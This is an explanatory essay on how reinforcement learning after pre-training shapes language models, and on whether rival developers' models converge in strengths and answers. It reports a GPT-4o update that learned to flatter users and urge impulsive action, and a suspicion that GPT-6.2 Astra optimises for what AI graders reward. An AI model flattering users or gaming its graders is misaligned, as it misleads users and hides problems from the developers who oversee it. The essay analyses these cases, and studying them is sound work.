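The developer then decides what the grader rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether ChatGPT's answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (a published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and says that their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

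Developers also have to decide how to handle the length of a model's reasoning, because RL often makes models reason for longer, and the company pays for every token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a reward for correct answers, minus a penalty for thinking time. On problems such as those from AIME, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again and improved further.

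The size of such a penalty affects how long a model learns to reason. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a model can solve 80% of some problems with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 95% with 40,000. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, the short approach earns 0.75 on average and the long one 0.55, so RL favours the short approach even though it is 15 percentage points less accurate. At a tenth of that penalty, the long approach earns more, 0.91 compared with 0.795. Meta says it needs efficient reasoning because it serves billions of people. A company that sells to mathematicians might set the penalty much lower.

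Finally, developers choose their models' character. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it designed the default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. It also acknowledged that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. No program can check whether a personality is correct, so this choice depends heavily on the company's taste.

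### Environments built with benchmarks in mind

Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams that produce new RL environments and add them to the training mix. He thinks these teams take inspiration from public tests, mostly without meaning to. They want the model to look good on release day, so they ask what RL training would help with the tests people will look at. Patel replied that, in that case, the human researchers are the ones really doing the reward hacking.

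This is partly hearsay and partly a guess, but it would explain why models can do better on tests than in everyday work. Microsoft AI calls its whole development process a "hill-climbing machine" and charts its RL runs' progress by their scores on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified. Tracking a benchmark gives a team a strong reason to prefer tasks that raise the score, though that is not the same as building tasks to resemble the benchmark.

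Scale AI supplies training data and RL environments to AI developers, so it sees some of what several companies are ordering. Chetan Rane, who runs its products for agents and RL environments, said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier. He also said that models were diverging more than they had a year earlier, when every company was trying to build basic intelligence. He said some companies were now concentrating on coding, some on business customers and some on consumers.

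Scale sells these environments, so it gains if developers believe that the right ones will make their models stand out. Rane's figure is a share of Scale's own work, so it could rise because developers do more RL, because they get less of their other training data from Scale, or both. He also described companies' aims, but didn't measure how different their models had become.

A controlled experiment shows more directly that the choice of training tasks matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model with RL on 48,000 maths problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, which made up about a tenth of its tasks. Both copies got better at maths. When the models were given many attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a programming test, one copy solved more problems than the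 base model and the other solved fewer.

Cheng and colleagues compared the approaches that Qwen took to 240 questions before and after RL on maths. For one programming question, the base model used three different approaches in 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search every time. Across all the questions, the average number of approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They suggest that RL makes a model more likely to use the approaches that worked on its training problems, including on new problems that look similar. This would make the model better at new problems where those approaches work, but worse at ones that need an approach the training didn't reward.

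The effect of a training environment also depends on the base model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same maths problems, its scores on many other tasks moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's.

### How much RL developers do

These choices matter more when developers do a lot of RL, but few say how much they do. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives a rough ratio for most models released before reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The table also includes two figures from earlier sections.

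| Model | Training counted | Computation relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | RLHF | under 2% |
| Most models before late 2024 | All post-training | about 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 3.75% |
| Composer 2 | Everything Cursor added to Kimi K2.5, including text prediction | about 300% |

Epoch AI says that developers then learned to scale post-training so that tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. When post-training uses 1% as much computation as pre-training, tripling it adds about 2% to the total, while tripling pre-training adds about 200%. Given that difference, it is unsurprising that RL grew quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that RL computation rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

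RL can't stay cheap, though. *How well does RL scale*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, puts RL at about 1% of the training cost of the first reasoning models. Two tenfold increases in RL on the same base model would make it as expensive as pre-training. Sutskever said in late 2025 that companies had already passed that point, but he was repeating what people say on Twitter. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that Cursor disclosed spending more on RL for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training its base model. This is a second-hand account of one coding model, so it is weak evidence about the largest general models.

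*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. If so, OpenAI's RL turned a single base model into products of very different ability. But this is an outside firm's account, not a disclosure by OpenAI.

### Predictable gains with different ceilings

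Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing what extra RL buys. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

*R<sub>C</sub>* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / [1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>],

where *R<sub>C</sub>* is the success rate after an amount *C* of computation, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the computation that achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

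For example, a model that starts at 25%, with a ceiling of 61% and a *B* of 2, solves 43% of problems at *C*<sub>mid</sub>. Tripling the computation brings it to 57%. Tripling it again brings it only to about 61%, even though the second tripling adds twice as much computation as had been used until then.

The researchers combined the best settings they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. Developers can use such predictions to abandon a poor recipe early. Comparing only the scores after a short run could lead them to choose the wrong one, because some recipes that looked better at first ended up worse.

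The ceiling depended on the recipe. Khatri and colleagues ran versions of published recipes from DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company MiniMax, along with one called DAPO, and ScaleRL beat all of them, with a ceiling of 61%. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that trains it compute slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer to reduce this mismatch raised one recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Removing that fix from the complete ScaleRL recipe made little difference, so the effect of one setting depends on the others.

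Yue and colleagues had found that the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Their runs were much shorter, though, and Khatri and colleagues varied precision, batch size and the length of attempts as well as the algorithm. Longer attempts and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger starting model also raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the RL computation.

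These ceilings apply to 1,000 held-out maths problems from the same collection as the training problems. They show that two companies could get different amounts of improvement from the same model and tasks, but not that their models would have different balances of strengths. A short test with maths and code together gave smooth curves for both. Cheng and colleagues later found that how well such curves predict the rest of a run depends on the mix of training tasks and the subject being tested.

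Meta and Microsoft AI both report steady "log-linear" gains, meaning that each doubling of RL adds about the same number of points. A company can see such gains until shortly before they level off, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight when RL is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Meta also reports that Muse Spark improved smoothly on tasks it hadn't trained on, which would be good evidence of transfer if the company had said how different those tasks were. *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's training data and methods among the things Meta didn't disclose.

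### How much a model can learn from one reward

Ord makes a more basic argument about the limits of RL in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Ord measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pre-training, a model gets information from every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, or about 11 bits for a model that uses only token frequencies, because some tokens are much more common than others. A well-trained model can usually predict most of what comes next, so Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of its training.

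In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns one thing about it. If it passes with probability *p*, the result carries

−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits.

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, about 0.14 when *p* is 2%, and about 0.08 when *p* is 99%. A reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than text. For long tasks done by agents, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which makes the ratio about 3 million.

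Ord uses this to predict that RL will make models very good at what developers train them on, while surprising new abilities elsewhere become rarer. Pre-training that improved a model at the tasks its makers cared about also improved it at Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction. He recalls that DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but that training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another.

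If he is right, the choice of environments matters a great deal. But Ord points out that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always worth knowing whether a repair works but usually not worth knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made a large gain on AIME from 5.3 million attempts, which gave it at most 5.3 million bits of information about which answers were right, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. So little information could be enough if RL mostly selects among things the model can already do. Choosing one of three solution formats, as the small models in *Echo Chamber* did, takes under 2 bits, while teaching a model thousands of facts it has never seen would take far more. Ord's arithmetic therefore fits well with the idea that RL relies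 on coverage, and it is less worrying for developers whose base models already cover the skills they want.

Developers can also get more information from each attempt. Ord mentions partial credit, though he doubts a model could usefully extract more than a few bits from it. Sutskever expects value functions to help, because they estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without finishing the game. Sutskever thinks value functions would only make RL faster, since RL could learn the same things without them. Cursor's written hints for Composer 2.5 also add information, by giving the model a target for individual tokens.

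Researchers also disagree about cost. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord argues that most of the first reasoning models' gains came from reasoning for longer, which adds to the cost of every answer. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, and that there is little data on how RL scales. Falling costs address the concern about expense, but not Ord's prediction about breadth.

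### GPT-4o learns to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's later account, the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

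The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked good when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If that weight drops to 60% and each signal's scores stay the same, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Even a small lead can have a large effect. Under the formula for RL with a penalty, a difference of 0.04 with a *β* of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of flattering to frank replies by about 55.

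This is a case of objective mismatch that OpenAI's checks missed. The new model did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

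Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation, which the company presented as provisional. Still, the episode shows that changes made after pre-training can alter a model's character in a single update, in ways that ordinary maths and coding scores don't detect.

### Early complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at about 5% of the cost. The comparison isn't quite even, since Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113.

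Many early users found Astra very capable but hard to work with. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected their reactions on his Substack, thezvi, describes it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The media company Every, which tests new models on its own work, said none of its staff loved Astra. They found that it wrote worse than before and stopped too early when asked to build a whole application. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

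These opinions all come from people who chose to comment in the first days after release, and they aren't unanimous. Several mathematicians and programmers said that Astra solved problems that had defeated other models. One user thought it wrote more clearly than the leading Claude models, contrary to Every's verdict. SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% on a measure of alignment, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting.

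Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the model behaves this way. Mowshowitz thinks, based on its behaviour, that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. That would be another mismatch between what developers reward and what they want. OpenAI also stresses that the model uses fewer tokens, so another guess is that training penalised length heavily, which could make a model stop early.

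In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had claimed substantial improvements in how well the previous version understood what users intend. Every's staff liked much of that model's work, according to Parrott, one of the testers, although it tended to add text and buttons that nobody had asked for. If the opinions about both versions hold up, they suggest that a model can get better at hard tasks without getting better at understanding requests, and that a developer's models can get worse at understanding requests from one release to the next.

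### What pulls models together

Developers' models can also end up similar, partly because of distillation. Ord's arithmetic helps explain its appeal. Suppose one company's model finds a correct solution of 10,000 tokens through RL. The reward gives that model at most 1 bit of information. A second company that trains its model on the written solution gets a signal from every token. Even if the model could already predict each token fairly well, so that each provides only 0.3 bits, the total is 3,000 bits. The second company also skips all the failed attempts, so copying the solution takes much less compute than finding it again through RL.

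Distillation copies the teacher model's approaches to problems as well as its answers. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, RL strengthens every approach that works on the training problems, in proportion to how often the model already used it, whereas training on worked solutions strengthens only the approaches the teacher used. If two companies distilled from DeepSeek R1, their models would therefore both move towards R1's way of solving problems, even if they had started with different approaches.

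A student model can copy its teacher poorly when the two don't match. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Outside maths, the smaller Qwen model improved on some tasks and got worse on many, while Gemma got worse on everything they tested.

It is unclear how often companies distill their rivals' models. Ettinger and colleagues and Yang and colleagues openly report using other developers' models as teachers, and OpenAI says that it trains partly on responses written by "existing models", without naming them. *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) discusses whether distillation explains the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI looked for indirect evidence in companies' spending. Companies that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so a larger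 share of their research computation should go into final training runs. MiniMax's figures fit this prediction, but those of Z.ai, another Chinese company, don't. Epoch AI had data from only three companies and calls the evidence inconclusive.

Microsoft AI rejects distillation, saying that it adds abilities faster but leaves a model harder to steer and less robust. The company started RL from a model that had not been trained on written-out reasoning from other models. It reports that the resulting model is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests, which suggests that two companies can reach similar scores without one distilling the other's model.

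Shared suppliers could have a similar effect to shared teachers. Scale AI works for Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, according to Kantrowitz. If a supplier sells the same simulated banking website to three companies, their models will practise the same steps. The shared supplier may matter little if each company orders its own environments, and Rane's remarks about divergence suggest that at least some orders differ.

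Shared benchmarks may have a stronger effect, because every company sees the same ones. OpenAI reports its models' scores on FrontierCode 2.0, a test written by Cognition, which trains its own coding models on similar principles. One company's idea of good engineering can therefore become a target for its competitors, especially when they compete for places on public leaderboards. Sutskever's account of how teams choose environments counts against his view that RL is where models start to differ. If teams at every company take their inspiration from the same tests, their models should become more alike in what those tests measure, and continue to differ mainly in character and in work that no popular benchmark covers.

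## How alike released models are in strengths and in answers

If developers' choices of training tasks matter, the effect should be visible in the scores of released models. It is hard to see because scores tend to rise together, and a newer, larger model usually beats an older one at coding, science and puzzles. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that Gemini 3 led on nineteen varied benchmarks in the results Google published at its release. To compare models' relative strengths, researchers first have to separate them from each model's overall level.

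### One large component and one small one

Principal component analysis is a standard way to do this. It starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first component is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

Suppose four models take a coding test and a maths test. They score 30 and 30, 50 and 50, 75 and 65, and 65 and 75. The first component is the sum of the two scores, which accounts for 96% of the variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are). The other 4% comes from the difference between the two scores, which is zero for the two weaker models. If we leave those models out, the difference accounts for all the variance, because the two best models have the same total. So there can be a large general component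 even when the leading models clearly differ.

Epoch AI applied this method to the scores behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component accounted for about half the variance in scores and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The largest weights were fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions. So a model that did well on one of these benchmarks usually did well on the others.

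Epoch AI tested whether the smaller components meant anything by comparing them with the components of random data of the same shape. Only one stood out, and only barely. Its weights were positive for tests of agents, such as office work in a simulated company, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative for understanding videos, another visual test and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o.

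These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the statistical evidence for the Claude component is weak. Many models also lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the most similar models, which can exaggerate patterns already in the data. The result does match Anthropic's well-known focus on coding agents.

Epoch AI offers two readings of the general component. In the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" reading, separate abilities each need their own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Scores would rise together under either reading.

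Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic worked hard on agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths without further investment. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised RL environments stronger evidence, though RL could still carry over well to other tasks. The transfer experiments described earlier suggest something in between, since RL on maths also improved coding, but practice in one simulated environment rarely helped in another.

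Some of the general component may reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed OpenLLM Leaderboard results and argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size helps determine several abilities, which in turn determine the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which fitted the data better than the usual factor analysis.

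The age of the models matters in a similar way. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. But one of those benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Tests might agree much less about models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones customers choose between.

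### Why competition can leave models different

Shared benchmarks give every developer the same target, so we might expect their models to converge. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyse this as a game in which developers divide their investment among skills such as maths and coding. Each developer has a production function, which describes the abilities it gets from a given investment. These functions can differ because one company may need less investment than another to improve the same skill.

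A developer tries to beat its rivals without spending too much. Its pay-off is

*u<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* · mean<sub>*j*</sub> *σ*(*θ<sub>ik</sub>* − *θ<sub>jk</sub>*) − *c*(*x<sub>i</sub>*),

where *θ<sub>ik</sub>* is developer *i*'s ability at skill *k*, *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that skill in the evaluation, and *σ* converts a lead over rival *j* into a probability of winning. The mean is over all the rivals, and *c* is the cost of the developer's total investment *x<sub>i</sub>*.

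If all developers have the same production function, the game has an equilibrium in which they all build the same model. (In an equilibrium, no developer can do better by changing only its own investment.) Comparative advantage can prevent this. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers invest in two equally important skills. An investment of *x* gives a developer an ability of log(1 + *x*) in its strong skill and a quarter of that in its weak one. Each unit of investment costs 1/18.

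Suppose each developer invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing in its weak one. Each then wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its strong skill. Investing slightly more there would raise its overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, which only just covers the cost. Investing in its weak skill instead would raise the win rate by only 1/36 per unit, so neither developer has a reason to change. If the weak skill were more than half as productive as the strong one, each developer would also invest in it, and the two models would become more alike.

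But developers with very different production functions can still produce similar models. In another example, 65% of the weight is on one skill, and each developer has its own efficient way of improving it, so their capability profiles have almost the same shape. Two companies with different base models and RL recipes could converge in the same way if they both aimed mainly at one popular benchmark.

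Raman and colleagues then looked at ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The data covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The researchers used eight categories, including coding, maths, creative writing and following instructions.

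At each date, they took the category scores of each developer's best model and subtracted the model's overall strength and the general level of each category. For example, a model that is 30 points above average overall and 45 above average in coding has a relative strength of 15 points in coding. Developers' relative strengths were about as similar to one another as in randomly shuffled data, so there was little sign of one common profile. But some developers resembled each other. Models from Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and maths, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to a different group.

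Epoch AI had found Claude and OpenAI's models at opposite extremes. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this, since people who vote on chat replies don't see how well a model operates a computer or understands a video. How alike two developers' models look depends on which abilities researchers measure.

In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's models stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. For example, Cohere's models were always relatively strong in creative writing. If relative strengths changed at random each quarter, practically none would have been so consistent. Some of this consistency may be because a developer's best model can stay the same for months. Developers became more specialised for a while and then less so, as measured by the overall size of their relative strengths.

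Developers also improved most where they were behind. When a developer trailed its best rival by 10 more points in a category, its next release improved by about 4.8 points more in that category, after allowing for differences between developers, categories and quarters. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Raman and colleagues found that noise in the ratings couldn't explain the whole pattern, although a developer whose model got a low rating by bad luck would also seem to improve later.

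Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Use also spread out on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, where the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure accounts for unequal shares, so three developers with 80%, 10% and 10% of the use count as only about 1.5.

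So developers' models became closer in overall quality while some of their relative strengths persisted. The data don't show that leaderboards caused either trend. A company that pays little attention to LM Arena might still catch up in coding because its customers asked for better coding or because it distilled a rival's model. OpenRouter also handles only a small part of all model use, and some of its traffic goes to models that software chose automatically.

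### Who led on what in autumn 2026

Many published comparisons rely on developers' own figures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models itself, published results on 27 October for the nine tests in version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. The models of five developers led at least one test:

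| Test | Kind of task | Leading model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Physics | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 68% |
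| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48 (index) |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,812 (Elo rating) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 33% |

Artificial Analysis ran the models on FrontierCode and the physics questions in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. It ran most of the leading models at maximum effort, but GPT-6 Astra's physics score comes from a lower setting. Some of the leads are small. In physics, Astra scored three points more than another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a difference of about one question out of 40. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science is about three tasks out of 70.

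The table was out of date a day later. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's next model ranked first on four of the nine tests (HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA). It didn't lead in coding or in knowledge work as a whole. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science and on tests of building 3D scenes and planning for robots. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra in physics, factual knowledge and HLE-Diamond.

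Google's progress with coding agents fits the finding that developers catch up where they lag. The company had long been weak in this area. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that by 18 November, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 on a separate index of coding agents, against 58 for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Google's model ran in Google's coding tool and the Claude models in Anthropic's, so the scores reflect the tools as well as the models.

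A developer's new model can also be worse than its last one at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the overall Intelligence Index, but 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas, a test of answering questions about software, because it more often left out key facts.

The effort setting can matter more than the choice of developer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. Google's best model as of 27 October scored 50. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model the highest score, 65, but at over $26 and 44 minutes per task. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that with Fable at a slightly lower setting, the leading models are tied at 62.

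Safety measures also affect scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis benchmark covering eleven fields, on which the best model scored only 12%. Opus 5.5 was best at quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, while GPT-6 Astra was best at materials science and at tasks related to improving AI itself. Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly won in software engineering. It was also best in biology, probably because its safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were weaker. Such filters lowered the overall scores of Opus and Astra. A model may therefore score low in biology or cybersecurity because its company restricts what it can do, even if training gave it the ability.

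Kan and colleagues also found that models from one family sometimes had very similar peaks. This suggests that a developer's models share something that shapes their profiles, but it could be the pre-training data, the post-training recipe or the filters.

### The same word from 105 models

Models with different strengths may still give the same answer when many answers would do. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested this with 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each of 105 models from more than 20 developers answered most of the prompts eight times. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. They answered "hammer" 95% of the time for a tool and "carrot" 92% of the time for a vegetable. When they could pick any word, they picked "serendipity" 46% of the time.

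Parikh scored each model by how unusual its answers were. An answer that makes up a share *s* of the other models' answers scores about −log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits. If half of their answers are the same it scores 1 bit, and if a quarter are it scores 2. These are the averages for different kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Number of models | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| US frontier | 53 | 1.54 |
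| Enterprise | 7 | 1.56 |
| Chinese developers | 27 | 1.59 |
| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 |
| Trained for a persona or by a community | 6 | 2.50 |

The US and Chinese averages are almost equal, so both groups are about equally typical of the whole panel. If US models had tended to give one answer and Chinese models another, the US models would have scored about 1 bit lower, because there are twice as many of them. The two groups must therefore mostly give the same answers.

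Models from the same company can differ by much more than that. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19 bits and Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76. Fable named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts.

The agreement doesn't seem to come from the one-word format, since oak still made up 95% of the trees when Parikh left out that instruction. The most popular answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the models aren't simply choosing the most common word. When models avoid the usual answer, they often agree on the next one too. Mustard, for example, made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian.

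People's answers vary more than the models' do. In 20 categories with comparable data, the most popular answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. About 31% of people named oak, and 14% named an orange as a fruit. The models named an orange only 3 times in 828. The comparison is rough because the human data come from American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group of people would probably vary even more.

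Some of the conformity comes from how companies serve their models. For 25 models that let users switch off written reasoning, the average score was 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. Many services also ignore requests to change the sampling temperature, so researchers can't make every model sample the same way. Parikh disclosed that Claude models helped write the analysis code, but he published the code and transcripts so others can check the results.

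### Different skills and styles, similar ideas

One-word answers are a narrow test of whether models have similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues studied open-ended requests. According to Parikh, they used 26,000 queries and found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave very similar answers. AI judges and reward models preferred the most typical responses. Developers who use such judges to score RL attempts may be rewarding the same typical answers.

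Longer answers are harder to compare, because two texts can share a topic and a tone without making the same point. Researchers often use a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence from *Artificial Hivemind* and found that 20–32% of pairs of truly different answers met its threshold for counting as similar. Some of the similarity remained under their stricter test, but the original figures probably overstated it.

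Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take a difference in style for a difference in content. In a pilot study, Parikh used a similar measure on longer answers, and ERNIE 4.5, a Chinese model, appeared to have the most unusual content. When he read its answers, he found that the difference came from their length and formatting. With one-word answers, ERNIE was in the more conventional half of the models and never gave an answer that no other model gave.

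Even when models nearly always agree on a one-word answer such as "oak", their rare other answers can carry faint traces of their origin. Parikh found that models of the same family shared more of these less popular answers than chance would explain. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected by chance. He also cites researchers who identified model families from single-token answers to trivial prompts.

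Strengths can differ for a similar reason, because most benchmarks measure how well a model carries out an idea and few measure how original the idea is. Suppose a biologist asks two models how to test a drug. Each proposes the same experiment 80% of the time, but one analyses the results correctly in 90% of attempts and the other in 50%. A benchmark of finished analyses would show a large gap between them. But if the biologist wanted a second opinion, both models would propose that experiment at least 64% of the time. Qin and colleagues found that RL improved execution more than planning in small models, which suggests that RL could widen the gap in scores without making the proposals more varied.

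In his exchange with Sutskever, Patel asked about the diversity of ideas. A team made up of the best model from each company might be less diverse than the companies' benchmark results suggest. The census doesn't test this directly, since naming a tree is much easier than proposing an experiment, and the models might vary more on questions that need long reasoning.

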